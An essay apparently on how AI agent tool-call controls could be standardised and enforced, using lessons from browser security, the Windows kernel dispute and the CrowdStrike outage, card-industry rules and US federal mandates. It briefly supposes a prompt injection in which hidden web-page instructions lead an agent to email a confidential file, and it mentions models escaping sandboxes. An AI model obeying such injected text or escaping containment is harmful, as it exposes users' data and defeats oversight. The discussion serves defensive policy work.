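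The W3C group responsible for Do Not Track struggled to agree even on what "tracking" meant. The Digital Advertising Alliance walked out of the talks, Consumer Watchdog reported in *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*. The final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), defined how a site could describe its behaviour but left compliance requirements to separate documents. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because too few companies had deployed the standard.

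Both cases closely resemble the labels that MCP servers attach to their tools. If a host refused any tool without a label, developers would add labels. But if the label "read-only" avoids a confirmation prompt and "destructive" triggers one, some developers will choose "read-only" for the same reason that Amazon sent `AMZN`. The mappings in COAZ have the same weakness because the server's developer writes them. Do Not Track is more like an instruction in a model's prompt, which may state the user's wishes clearly without making anyone follow them.

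### Content Security Policy: sound enforcement of unsound rules

Browsers did have full power to enforce Content Security Policy (CSP). It protects against cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone slips their own code into a page of a trusted website, for example through a comment form. The visitor's browser would normally run that code as if it were part of the site. With CSP, the site sends a rule that states which code the browser may run:

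```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://cdn.example
```

Under this policy, the browser runs scripts from the site itself and from one outside host, and blocks the rest. CSP is a kind of action policy. Each site writes its own rules, but the language, the interception point and the enforcement are the same in every major browser.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) tested how well sites had written their rules. They worked at Google and could search an index of about 100 billion pages from more than a billion hosts. Roughly 1.7 million of those hosts sent a policy. Many had copied the same text from an e-commerce product, so the researchers removed duplicates, which left 26,011 distinct policies. Their software then checked each one for known ways of running an attacker's script.

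"CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!" found a way past 94.72% of the Content Security Policy (CSP) policies it examined, and 99.34% of the hosts that used CSP got no protection from cross-site scripting. The most common fault was the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which allows scripts written directly into the page, including an attacker's. Of the 22,425 enforced policies meant to restrict scripts, 87.63% used the keyword without the safeguard that would have cancelled it.

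Even strict policies often failed. The researchers found 2,437 without `unsafe-inline` or blanket permissions, and their software could bypass 51.05% of them, mostly because of a host on the approved list. Suppose `cdn.example` offers a data service that begins its reply with whatever function name the request contains. An attacker can insert a script that requests the service with malicious code in place of the name, and the browser will run the reply because it comes from an approved host. Of the 15 hosts that sites approved most often, 14 had a weakness of this sort. A typical policy listed 12 hosts, and the site's developers controlled few of them.

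Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that site owners could not keep such lists safe, and proposed having them approve individual scripts instead. For each visit, the server generates a random value, called a nonce, and puts it both in the policy and on every script that belongs to the page. An attacker cannot guess the nonce, so the browser will not run a script the attacker injects. A new keyword, `strict-dynamic`, lets an approved script load others, which spares developers much of the rewriting.

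Ten years later, more sites have a policy, but many policies are still weak. HTTP Archive found CSP on 21.9% of sites in 2025. Among sites whose policies used keywords to control scripts, 92% included `unsafe-inline` and about 20% used nonces. In the June 2026 crawl, Report URI counted 170,057 sites with a policy, and 46.8% of all policies contained `unsafe-inline`. That share is lower than HTTP Archive's 92% largely because many of the policies Report URI counted do not cover scripts. Both figures overstate the danger somewhat, since browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when a nonce is present. Report URI sells tools for improving these policies, so it has an interest in finding them weak, but HTTP Archive's figures also suggest that many are.

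Site owners have practical reasons for leaving the rules weak, because tightening them may break a page such as the checkout, and owners will probably notice nothing if they leave them loose. Roth, Barron and colleagues used archived pages to follow 10,000 prominent sites and described a long struggle to introduce CSP. Sites can start in a report-only mode, in which the browser records violations but blocks nothing. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) reports that 56% in that study never moved beyond this mode. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites another study in which 86% of sites could not have adopted a strict policy, because scripts on their pages added code that such a policy forbids.

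A company with enough engineers can adopt strong policies. Cross-site scripting accounted for 30% of Google's rewards for vulnerability reports in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023, after Google had moved its services to strict policies, according to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*. Other security work at Google may have contributed to the fall.

The lesson for agents is that a common syntax spreads much faster than the skill to write good rules in it. The short Rego rule for Lee's agent, for example, was valid but did not check the copy field for outsiders. A list of approved tools could fail the way CSP's lists of approved hosts did if one of the tools can fetch any web address or run any command an attacker supplies.

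Browser makers have had more success when they chose the rule themselves. A cookie's SameSite setting limits whether the browser sends the cookie with requests that start on other websites, which helps stop one site from acting in the user's name on another. Browser makers introduced a moderately strict default for sites that don't set a value. *Fetch Me If You Can* summarises a study of 500,000 sites, which found that by March 2021 only 18.94% set a value themselves. The others could rely on the default.

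Report URI saw the same pattern over ten years of crawls. Protections that a hosting company could switch on for its customers spread quickly, while those that each site had to configure stalled. For example, 289,021 sites now send a header that tells browsers where to report errors, and about 97% of them direct those reports to Cloudflare, which enabled the feature by default.

### Who could play the browser's part for agents

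Suppose Lee's agent again proposes to email Ana at the partner company. The host application, the model provider, a cloud gateway, the registry that listed the email tool and the mail service could each refuse some part of the process. Each one's power to impose a standard depends on what it can check and what it would lose by refusing.

The host is most like a browser. It has the whole conversation, passes on the tool call, and can refuse to connect to a server. Hosts such as Claude Code and Cursor already have hooks that can stop a call. A host's maker could announce a date after which its product would connect only to servers with a COAZ mapping.

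The maker would risk losing more users by refusing a tool than Google does by dropping a small certificate authority. A website can replace its certificate and show visitors the same page, but if the host rejects the only tool for a company's mail system, Lee's email does not go out, and Lee may switch to a product that sends it. The maker could avoid that loss if its main competitors adopted the same date, as browser makers do when they agree on new rules in the Forum. Hosts are not yet close to such an agreement, since they differ even in how strictly they follow MCP's existing defaults for unlabelled tools.

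A model provider supplies many hosts at once, so its conditions could reach further. It can train the model not to propose certain calls, and it can close a customer's account. Where it runs the agent on its own servers, it can also disable a built-in tool. Training alone is unreliable, as attackers showed by manipulating the model in Uchibeke's 2026 contest.

The provider could also make an outside check a condition of service, but it would have trouble verifying that customers ran the check. The host usually sends the result of a tool call back to the model, which shows that the call ran but not whether a policy engine approved it. The provider would have to take the customer's word, as Internet Explorer did with P3P. If it closed an account for breaking the condition, it would lose a paying customer, who could go to another provider or run a downloadable model.

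A cloud gateway such as Amazon's or Airia's can refuse a call with little downside for its operator, because the customer normally wrote the rule. Operators could also copy Cloudflare and switch on a few default rules for every customer, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes a database. Customers would complain when these rules blocked legitimate work, and some would turn them off. The larger limitation is that a gateway cannot control companies that do not use it or calls that bypass it.

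A tool registry, the catalogue where developers find MCP servers, can refuse to list a server or remove it later. But developers can install tools from elsewhere, and a strict registry would lose entries to a lenient one. An inspection at listing would also have missed the backdoor in postmark-mcp, which appeared in a later version. It is also unclear what a registry should require, since developers would be grading their own tools if it required labels.

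Public logs might serve a registry better. The registry could log the code and description of every release, as certificate logs record certificates, and hosts could refuse any release missing from the log. Researchers would then have a fixed record to search for suspicious changes. They would learn much less from it about a server that its owner runs remotely, because the owner could change the server's code without publishing a release.

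The mail service has an advantage over all of these because it handles the message whether the agent used an MCP tool, a command line or a script. It can reject the message or, if the call came through its own MCP server, ask for an extra permission first. A dominant mail or payment service might also have power over developers, who would have to meet its conditions to reach its customers. But it would risk losing business to a competitor that gave agents freer access. The mail service also has less information than the host about what the agent has read, and if the agent uses Lee's own login, the service may treat the agent's requests as Lee's.

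Judging by the web's record, services and large hosts could enforce the parts of a standard that software can verify. They could reject requests that lack a signed agent identity or do not follow the agreed format, much as a browser rejects an expired certificate. They could not enforce honest labels this way, because a false label looks the same as a true one. They could spread a baseline only by setting the default themselves, and they would probably have to keep it modest, since customers will switch off a default that stops their agents from working. The clearest sign that agents had a gatekeeper would be a large host or service that published a cut-off date, as Google did for Chunghwa, and kept to it despite customers' complaints.

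## Whether rival vendors gain by sharing: the endpoint record

Microsoft can shut a security product out of parts of Windows, much as Google can drop a certificate authority from Chrome. But Microsoft also sells security software, so companies in endpoint security, which protects PCs and servers, have long depended on a competitor. These companies agreed fairly easily on names for attacks and a format for logs, but they fought over access to the Windows kernel and over who may test their products, because both can determine which product a customer buys.

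### The dispute over the Windows kernel in 2006

Antivirus software has to see what other programs are doing and stop some of it. Some products did this by altering the kernel's code so that certain operations passed through their own code first. Viruses could alter the kernel too, and so take over the computer. In the 64-bit versions of Windows Vista, Microsoft included PatchGuard, which stops any program from changing the kernel.

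Symantec, then one of the largest antivirus companies, objected to PatchGuard. Its spokesperson, Cris Paden, called it "a good idea, but it shuts us out", according to Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006). Symantec wanted interfaces that would let its products keep working, but didn't ask Microsoft to remove the feature. McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times accusing Microsoft of excluding security companies from vital parts of the system, as Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reported.

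Ben Fathi, who ran Microsoft's security technology unit, replied that Microsoft had never supported other companies' changes to the kernel. He said these changes made Windows less stable, and that products relying on them broke whenever Microsoft changed the kernel itself. He also rejected an off switch, because he said virus writers would be the first to use it. He said most security products already worked through supported interfaces. Sophos, a British competitor of Symantec, told the newspaper that it did not feel locked out, so the damage probably depended on how each company had built its product.

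A second argument was about Windows Security Center, a panel that warned users when their PC had no working firewall or antivirus software. Symantec wanted to turn it off on its customers' PCs so they would see only Symantec's panel. Paden compared having both to driving with two sets of gauges. Fathi suspected that large vendors did not want customers to see the alternatives Security Center offered, and said smaller vendors saw it as a good way to market their products.

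In test versions of Vista, Symantec's software sent Microsoft's panel incorrect information about the PC's protection. Sophos believed Symantec was doing this deliberately to suppress warnings. The problem was soon fixed. The panel relied on each product's report about itself, just as an MCP host relies on a server's description of its own tools.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, pressed Microsoft on both points. On 13 October 2006, Microsoft's general counsel announced that PatchGuard would stay but that the company would create new kernel-level interfaces for security vendors (Microsoft, 2006, *Brad Smith Press Conference Transcript*). Microsoft would also let another company's panel take over a particular alert from Windows Security Center, which would resume the alert if the user removed that company's product. Microsoft made these changes worldwide, and released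 a draft of the kernel interface for comment that December (Cherry, 2007, *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published*).

### Equal access under the 2009 undertaking

Three years later the Commission was examining Microsoft's conduct more widely. In a proposed settlement, Microsoft (2009) offered to disclose certain interfaces that its own security products used. Microsoft said it made this change in response to feedback from security vendors. The final text took effect on 16 December.

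In that undertaking, Microsoft (2009) promised to document the Windows interfaces that its security products call and to let competing products use them. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft could disclose it to vendors privately, under a royalty-free licence and on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

Microsoft promised rivals equal treatment, and the promise did not mention the kernel. If Microsoft had moved its own security products out of the kernel, the promise would have required it to share only the interfaces those products then used. A rival with a new way to detect attacks also could not use the promise to demand an interface that Microsoft's own products did not need.

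The Internet Governance Project (2024) credits Microsoft's decision to open Windows with fostering a market worth nearly $15 billion a year. CrowdStrike, which entered in 2011, held about 20% of it. The project treats the 2006 changes and the 2009 undertaking as a single event. Symantec and McAfee were selling antivirus software before either, so open access did not create the market, but it probably helped keep it open to newcomers. The project also argues that access added risk, because every product in the kernel is another way for the whole computer to fail.

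### The CrowdStrike outage

That risk became real on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty data file for Falcon, its endpoint product. The file described suspicious behaviour for Falcon's driver to detect, but it caused the driver to read memory beyond the data it had received. Because the driver runs inside the kernel, the error crashed the whole computer rather than a single program.

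About 8.5 million PCs crashed. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations. Delta Air Lines cancelled almost 5,000 flights, according to *Microsoft blames Europe for Windows access that allowed CrowdStrike meltdown*, and the Internet Governance Project cites an estimate of $5 billion in damage.

A Microsoft spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that, because of the 2009 agreement, the company could not legally wall off Windows as Apple had done with its own system. Apple had begun moving other companies' extensions out of the Mac's kernel in 2019, according to MacRumors' *Microsoft Blames European Commission for Major Worldwide Outage* (2024), and the faulty file did not affect Macs. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and adapt its security.

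The text of the undertaking mostly supports the Commission. It would have stopped Microsoft from reserving kernel interfaces for its own security products, but not from building a safer interface for everyone, itself included. Microsoft could also have ended the undertaking from December 2019 by giving a year's notice. But it lacked a strong reason to redesign products that customers were already using. The outage gave Microsoft and its rivals a shared reason to do so, because a crash caused by any one of them could turn customers against all software in the kernel.

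### A shared interface outside the kernel

Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 and began work on the Windows endpoint security platform, a set of interfaces for products that run outside the kernel. In *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, Cimpanu (2026) writes that Microsoft involved major vendors in the design so that nobody could accuse it of favouring its own product, Defender. According to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, dozens of outside vendors contributed, and a Microsoft representative said that full participation required an "equal and transparent" process.

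The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Windows now monitors certain events itself and reports them to the security product, which runs like an ordinary application and can have Windows block them. The first release covers files, running programs, the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks resources inside the kernel. Windows has ways to recover if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

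Microsoft's *What's next* lists eight products that will use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release theirs by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike and ESET in early 2027. Microsoft has not given its own product, Defender, a head start: it is due in the first quarter of 2027, and only as a preview. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to follow in the first half of 2027.

The move out of the kernel is only partial, though. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes the platform as a way "to augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has. Sophos says its own product has five kernel drivers. Two watch files and programs, which the new platform covers. Two more watch network traffic, which Microsoft does not list among the areas for the first release. The fifth loads early in the PC's startup, and Windows requires such a driver from any vendor that wants to register as an antivirus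 product and switch Defender off.

Microsoft also restricted access to the early version, choosing testers from members of its Virus Initiative, a programme for security companies. Its published entry terms require an applicant to already sell a product that detects and removes malicious software as it appears. The applicant must also have a good reputation in the industry, sign a confidentiality agreement and a licence, and pass an independent laboratory's test every year. Microsoft does not accept everyone who applies. These are sensible precautions for software that can disable a PC, but they favour established companies. A start-up may have to build a product on the public interfaces before it can influence their design.

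The endpoint record is therefore mixed on whether rivals gain by sharing access. Regulators pushed Microsoft to share access in 2006 and 2009, when Microsoft saw mainly the drawbacks. In 2024 an accident gave Microsoft and its competitors a common interest, and they took about two years to produce an interface that covers part of what the kernel drivers do.

### Common names for attacks and a common log format

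Vendors had less trouble agreeing on how to describe an attack. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, published its ATT&CK catalogue in 2015. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as gaining access to a network, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. Each technique has a number. Stealing passwords from a computer's memory, for instance, comes under OS Credential Dumping, T1003.

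If two products both label an alert T1003, an analyst knows that both products have found the same kind of attack. Neither vendor has to reveal how its detection works, so they give up little by using a common vocabulary. MITRE also sells no endpoint product, so no vendor had to adopt a competitor's terms.

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) does a similar job for logs. Security products record events such as a program starting or a user logging in, but one product may label the user `user_name` and another `account`. A company that wants to search both logs together has to translate them first. OCSF gives the fields the same names and arrangement across products that use it.

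Amazon's cloud business and Splunk announced the format in 2022 with sixteen other companies, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro. They based it on a Symantec format, and the project moved to the Linux Foundation in 2024. Amazon and Splunk both sell services for storing and searching logs, and those services become more useful when many products send data in the same format. Microsoft, which has a competing service with its own log format, was not a founder.

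OCSF makes it easier for a customer to replace the product that stores the logs, but helps much less with replacing the product that detects attacks, because the detection rules stay with the vendor. For agents, competing suppliers could similarly agree to record every blocked email in the same format while each kept its own rules for deciding which emails to block.

### The fight over testing

Two products that claim to detect T1003 may catch different versions of it, and only a test can show customers which is better. Vendors have been far less willing to agree on tests, since a bad result can cost them sales.

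Security vendors and testing laboratories founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008. Its 2018 standard requires a laboratory to notify vendors before a public test, publish its test plan and let them comment. In September 2018 the testing company NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under American antitrust law. NSS Labs alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that did not follow the standard, and that some used their licence terms to prevent tests they had not approved.

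AMTSO replied that its standard was voluntary and made testing fairer and more transparent. CrowdStrike, which was already fighting NSS Labs in court over a 2017 test of its Falcon product, called the new suit baseless and accused NSS Labs of running a pay-to-play business.

A laboratory can set up a product badly and publish a misleading score, and advance notice of the test plan gives the vendor a chance to correct the mistake. But the vendor can also use the plan to prepare its product for the test, which makes the score a less reliable guide to what customers will get. Any agreement among the vendors to refuse to deal with other laboratories would have let them choose who tested their products.

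The antitrust case ended without a verdict. NSS Labs and CrowdStrike settled in 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew its 2017 findings about Falcon. It dropped the rest of the case that December and closed in October 2020. The boycott allegation therefore remains unproven, and AMTSO's rules were never tested at trial.

MITRE also tests products in its ATT&CK Evaluations, where its staff imitate a known group of attackers and record what each product detects or blocks. Vendors choose whether to take part, and MITRE does not name a winner. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all stayed out of the 2025 round for large organisations, saying they wanted to concentrate on developing their products. This explanation is plausible, since the tests take up engineers' time and vendors had long used the results selectively in their advertising. But their absence left customers without a current comparison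 of three major products on the same attacks.

All three companies still use ATT&CK's names, so a vendor can accept a common vocabulary but decline the test built on it. Vendors could also decline a conformance test for agent controls if it were voluntary. Microsoft's Virus Initiative avoids this problem by requiring members to take a laboratory test every year, although they can choose among several laboratories and need only reach the minimum score.

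### Shared names for agent risks

AI agents already have a rough counterpart to ATT&CK. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common web application weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The entries include agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and rogue agents.

Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and Lee's agent follows them by emailing a confidential file to Ana. A security product could reasonably report this as goal hijack, because the attacker changed what the agent was trying to do, or as tool misuse, because the agent used a legitimate email tool to cause harm. ATT&CK's techniques are much narrower than these categories, so two products are more likely to report the same one.

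The OWASP list is therefore useful for checking whether a product addresses a type of risk, and suppliers can adopt it without giving up customers. It does not name individual actions or define who counts as an outside recipient, so a company could not use it to move the email rule from one product to another.

### Microsoft's controls for agents on Windows

With agents, Microsoft again both owns the platform and sells controls. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published on 2 June, introduced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). A developer specifies what an agent may access, and Windows enforces those limits while the agent runs. MXC is separate from ACS, which checks individual steps of an agent's work against rules.

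MXC initially offers two forms of isolation. Process isolation runs model-written code inside a boundary and blocks access to files and network domains that the policy does not allow. It starts quickly, which suits coding agents, and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool has adopted it. Session isolation runs the agent under a separate Windows account, away from the employee's desktop, clipboard and keyboard. Windows can then attribute each action to the agent or the employee, which a mail service cannot do if the agent uses Lee's login. Microsoft also plans small virtual machines for riskier work, because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping weaker sandboxes.

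Process isolation could stop Lee's agent from opening a confidential file or contacting an unknown server, but it could not enforce the email rule, and neither could Aviatrix's firewall rules.

Companies manage the limits through other Microsoft products. Intune, which manages employees' devices, can require isolation and set rules about files. Entra manages identities, including the agent's. Agent 365 finds the agents running on a company's PCs, starting with OpenClaw, and Microsoft plans to extend it to Claude Code and others. Agent 365 will also work with Entra and Intune to apply MXC's limits to particular agents. Defender looks for malicious instructions aimed at the agent.

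Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* argues that early support from other companies signals that Microsoft does not intend MXC to lock customers in. OpenAI, NVIDIA, Manus and the makers of OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are working with MXC, which is good evidence that agents from different suppliers can run inside the containers. But these partners mostly supply agents or software for running them. It is less clear whether a company that competes with Agent 365 can set the limits and see the same events, and Microsoft's announcement names no such company.

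Microsoft may well allow it. The company makes MXC's software kit available to outside developers and invites them to contribute through GitHub. The history of the kernel suggests a narrower risk, that outsiders could use the containers but only Microsoft's management products would receive the full record of what happened inside them.

### When an independent supplier can survive

CrowdStrike's success shows that an independent company can do well on a competitor's platform. It had access to the same events as the platform owner, and customers could switch off Defender and use Falcon instead. An independent supplier of agent controls would need similar rights. Its product would have to receive each proposed tool call before the call runs, with the same context the platform's own controls get, and be able to block it. Customers would also need to be able to make the outside product's decision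 final, without paying for a second system that might overrule it.

Access alone would not give customers a reason to buy a specialist's controls. Many would probably accept adequate controls included in a licence they already had, even if the specialist's were somewhat better. The specialist has its best chance with companies that run agents on several platforms, such as Windows PCs, Amazon's cloud and a model provider's own servers. Each platform owner has most reason to improve the controls for its own platform, while an outsider can offer one set of rules for all of them. That advantage would disappear if a provider kept its built-in tools closed to outside checks, or if a company moved all its agents to a single platform.

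An experiment on Windows could show whether independent products get the same access as Microsoft's own. Engineers would run the same agent under Agent 365 and then under an independent product, and have it attempt the same emails, file deletions and payments. They would record which events each product received, how much context came with them, how long each check took and whether each block held. They should repeat the test after major Windows updates, since access that was equal at launch could become unequal if Microsoft's products received new interfaces first.

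Sales would provide the other evidence. Many companies will try an independent product while the field is new, so early sales would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if companies that already had Agent 365 renewed their contracts with an outside supplier after two or three years, and if some had moved their rules between the two products without rewriting them.

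## What large buyers and regulators add

Pressure from the European Commission helped Microsoft's rivals keep their access to Windows. A regulator or a large customer can go further and require specific security controls. The card brands imposed them on shops from 2004, and the US government imposed them on its own agencies in 2007 and on its software suppliers after 2021. These mandates spread common rules and formats quickly. Their effect on security is harder to establish, because a company can pass a yearly inspection or sign a form and then let its controls lapse. No US or EU authority has yet imposed a comparable mandate on AI agents' tool calls.

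### Card brands and the shops that accept cards

In the early 2000s Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had a security programme for businesses that handled their cards, so a shop that took all five had to follow five overlapping sets of rules. Shops were storing card numbers on computers connected to the internet, and thieves were stealing the numbers in bulk. In December 2004 the brands aligned their programmes in one document, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and two years later they founded a council to maintain it.

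PCI DSS sets baseline rules under 12 main headings. For example, merchants must encrypt card numbers they send over public networks and may not keep a card's security code after the bank approves the payment.

The brands enforce these rules through contracts. A merchant needs a bank, called the acquirer, to process its card payments, and the acquirer needs a contract with each brand. If a merchant falls short, the brand can fine the acquirer, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. Large merchants must have a formal assessment every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. In late 2006 Visa announced fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large US merchant that missed its deadlines, and offered acquirers $20 million in rewards for early compliance. By Visa's count, about three-quarters of the largest US merchants had shown that they complied by the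 end of 2007. Nevada wrote the standard into state law in 2009.

Many companies that passed the PCI DSS assessment later stopped meeting some of its requirements. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, reported that 55.4% still met every requirement at an interim check in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020.

Some certified companies also suffered large thefts. Heartland Payment Systems passed an assessment in April 2008, and thieves took about 130 million card numbers from it around that time. Target passed in September 2013, two months before thieves began copying data from 40 million cards used at its tills. After the Heartland breach, a Visa executive said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

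Visa's statement is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems. Investigators who know a breach occurred will look hard for a lapse, and PCI DSS has hundreds of detailed requirements that a company might have missed. By Verizon's figures, roughly half or more of all assessed companies would have failed the same inspection in those years, whether or not they had been breached. The standard may well have prevented thefts, but a fair test would need to compare similar companies that did and didn't comply with it.

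The brands later used a more direct incentive. From October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in a US shop generally fell on whichever side, the shop or the card's issuer, had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by the end of 2018 counterfeit fraud had fallen 76% at shops that had made the change. Some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips do not prevent, so total fraud fell by less. Still, a shop that installed chip terminals avoided counterfeit losses it would otherwise have borne, without having to satisfy an inspector.

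PCI DSS shows that a baseline can spread among very different businesses when they cannot refuse it. Since March 2025 it has also required merchants that run their own payment pages to keep a list of the scripts on those pages and confirm that each is authorised. Browsers offer Content Security Policy as a way to do this, but leave each site to decide whether to use it. But the card brands were in an unusual position, because they controlled access to the payment network, their member banks bore much of the fraud, and a card number needs the same protection in every shop. The same contracts could set conditions for payments that agents make. They would not help with Lee's email to Ana, because no comparable network connects the two companies.

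### One Windows configuration for the US government

The US government's common Windows configuration began with a trial in the Air Force, which worked with Microsoft on a single locked-down set-up for its PCs. The set-up made the PCs easier to manage and patch. In March 2007 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, told every agency to adopt common security settings for Windows XP and Vista by 1 February 2008. These settings became the Federal Desktop Core Configuration.

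In June 2007, OMB gave agencies contract language requiring suppliers to certify that their products worked on computers with these settings. Ordinary office programs also had to run without administrator rights. A software company that ignored the configuration therefore risked losing federal sales, even though only agencies had been told to change their settings.

Agencies needed a way to check hundreds of settings on each of their computers. NIST, the US standards agency, supplied one with the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP), a group of machine-readable formats. Suppose the rule is that a screen must lock after 15 minutes without use. The check works as follows:

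1. A checklist in a format called XCCDF contains the rule and the required value, 900 seconds.
2. A number from a shared list, the Common Configuration Enumeration, identifies the setting, so that every product refers to it in the same way.
3. A test in a language called OVAL gives the place where Windows stores the value and the comparison to make.
4. The scanner reads the value, compares it and records a pass or a failure in a standard report.

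Scanners from competing companies could use the same checklist. Independent laboratories tested the scanners under a NIST programme, and OMB required agencies to use ones that had passed. This testing is close to the conformance test that agent policies lack, because neither the buyer nor the seller had to trust the other about the result.

Compliance was still incomplete in March 2010, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that none of the 24 major agencies had put all the required settings on all the relevant computers. Agencies kept exceptions, often because an older program would not run with the required settings. That year the government replaced the configuration with a new baseline for Windows 7, and some of its rules, such as those on passwords, later fell out of favour. But the Defense Department still publishes security checklists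 in SCAP formats, and open-source scanners read them.

Part of this method would carry over to agents. A government could publish a small baseline, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent deletes a database, and a test that any supplier's product must pass. A scanner can check the Windows screen-lock setting because it is stored in a known place, but agents have no standard place for a rule about email, which one product may write in Rego and another in Cedar. An inspector would have to make each agent try to send a forbidden email, or the government would first have to require a common way of reporting which rules are switched on.

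### Software bills of materials and the attestation form

In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' Orion, a program for managing networks. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the attackers used it to break into around a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which used federal purchasing to improve software security.

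One of its tools was the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components inside a program. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, customers can search their lists to see which of their programs are affected. In July 2021 the Commerce Department said a list should give seven pieces of information for each component, including its supplier, name, version and relationship to other components. It accepted three existing formats for the lists.

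Two of those formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are now widely used. SPDX came from the Linux Foundation, where developers first used it to track software licences, and CycloneDX came from OWASP, which designed it for security work. The third, SWID tags, has been used much less for this purpose. The government accepted both SPDX and CycloneDX, so neither community had to adopt the other's format. Tools can translate between them, with some loss of detail. A buyer can therefore get the facts it needs without requiring a single format, as long as it specifies those facts precisely. An agency could treat ACS and AuthZEN the same way by listing what a decision request must contain and accepting either form.

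The order's other main tool was a signed statement from the supplier. OMB memorandum M-22-18, issued in September 2022, required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. The cybersecurity agency CISA released a common form in March 2024. A chief executive or a delegate signed it to confirm, for instance, that the company protected the systems it used to build its software and checked its code for known flaws. A deliberately false statement could lead to prosecution, but agencies did not routinely inspect the companies' practices.

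On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB's director, Vought (2026), called the old rules "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that they kept agencies from working out requirements suited to their own risks and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, but using the form is now optional. They may also ask suppliers for a bill of materials, as they could under the 2022 memorandum. Days before the withdrawal, Nick Polk, who heads OMB's federal cybersecurity branch, had promised to remove "very burdensome compliance requirements", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

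One objection, reflected in the title of Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), is that a supplier could previously sign the same form for every agency and may now face different terms at each. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) also describes a move from a single approach to requirements that each agency tailors. The change may suit a large agency with its own security engineers, but a small one may lack the staff to write good terms. A small supplier may also lack the staff to answer 20 questionnaires.

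Vought's complaint about paperwork is partly right, since signing a form promises security without testing it. Browsers had the same problem when they accepted websites' own descriptions of their privacy practices. But Vought offered no figures on what the form had cost or whether it had worked, and it had been in use for less than two years. His memorandum replaces this untested common requirement with many separate ones, which are also untested.

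The reversal also shows how easy this kind of mandate is to undo. A plan to write collection of the form into the federal procurement rules would have made it harder to reverse, but the Trump administration had already dropped that plan, according to Crowell & Moring. PCI DSS has lasted more than 20 years because the card brands still have a financial reason to enforce it. Bills of materials depend less on OMB because, from December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most digital products to draw one up in a common machine-readable format.

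### What NIST has published on agents and what it has promised

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, less than four weeks after OMB's reversal. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: support for standards written by industry, support for open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST promised research, guidelines and "further deliverables", but gave no dates. On the initiative's page, NIST describes its guidelines as voluntary and intended to inform the standards that companies develop, so the initiative could help suppliers agree but does not oblige them to.

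The most relevant project concerns agents' identities. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published on 5 February and open for comment until 2 April. It consists largely of questions, such as how a company should issue and revoke an agent's credentials, and whether the agent's permissions should change as its circumstances do. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that, if the project goes ahead, NIST would build working examples from commercial products in its laboratory and write a practical guide.

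By late October NIST had followed the paper with two blog posts. The first, *Back to the Future*, appeared on 27 August and drew on the public comments. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to that of the person or system operating it, and short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. It also names AuthZEN's API as a way to make more detailed authorization decisions. The mention is useful publicity for AuthZEN but does not require suppliers to adopt the API.

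The August post describes a risk for any baseline that requires agents to "ask a person first". Attackers have sometimes broken into accounts by sending login prompts until the owner approves one. NIST expects agents that ask too often to have a similar effect, with users clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving. A mandate that counted approvals could therefore make agents less safe. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. NIST also plans an online resource hub and formal publications, which would give buyers firmer text to cite in a contract.

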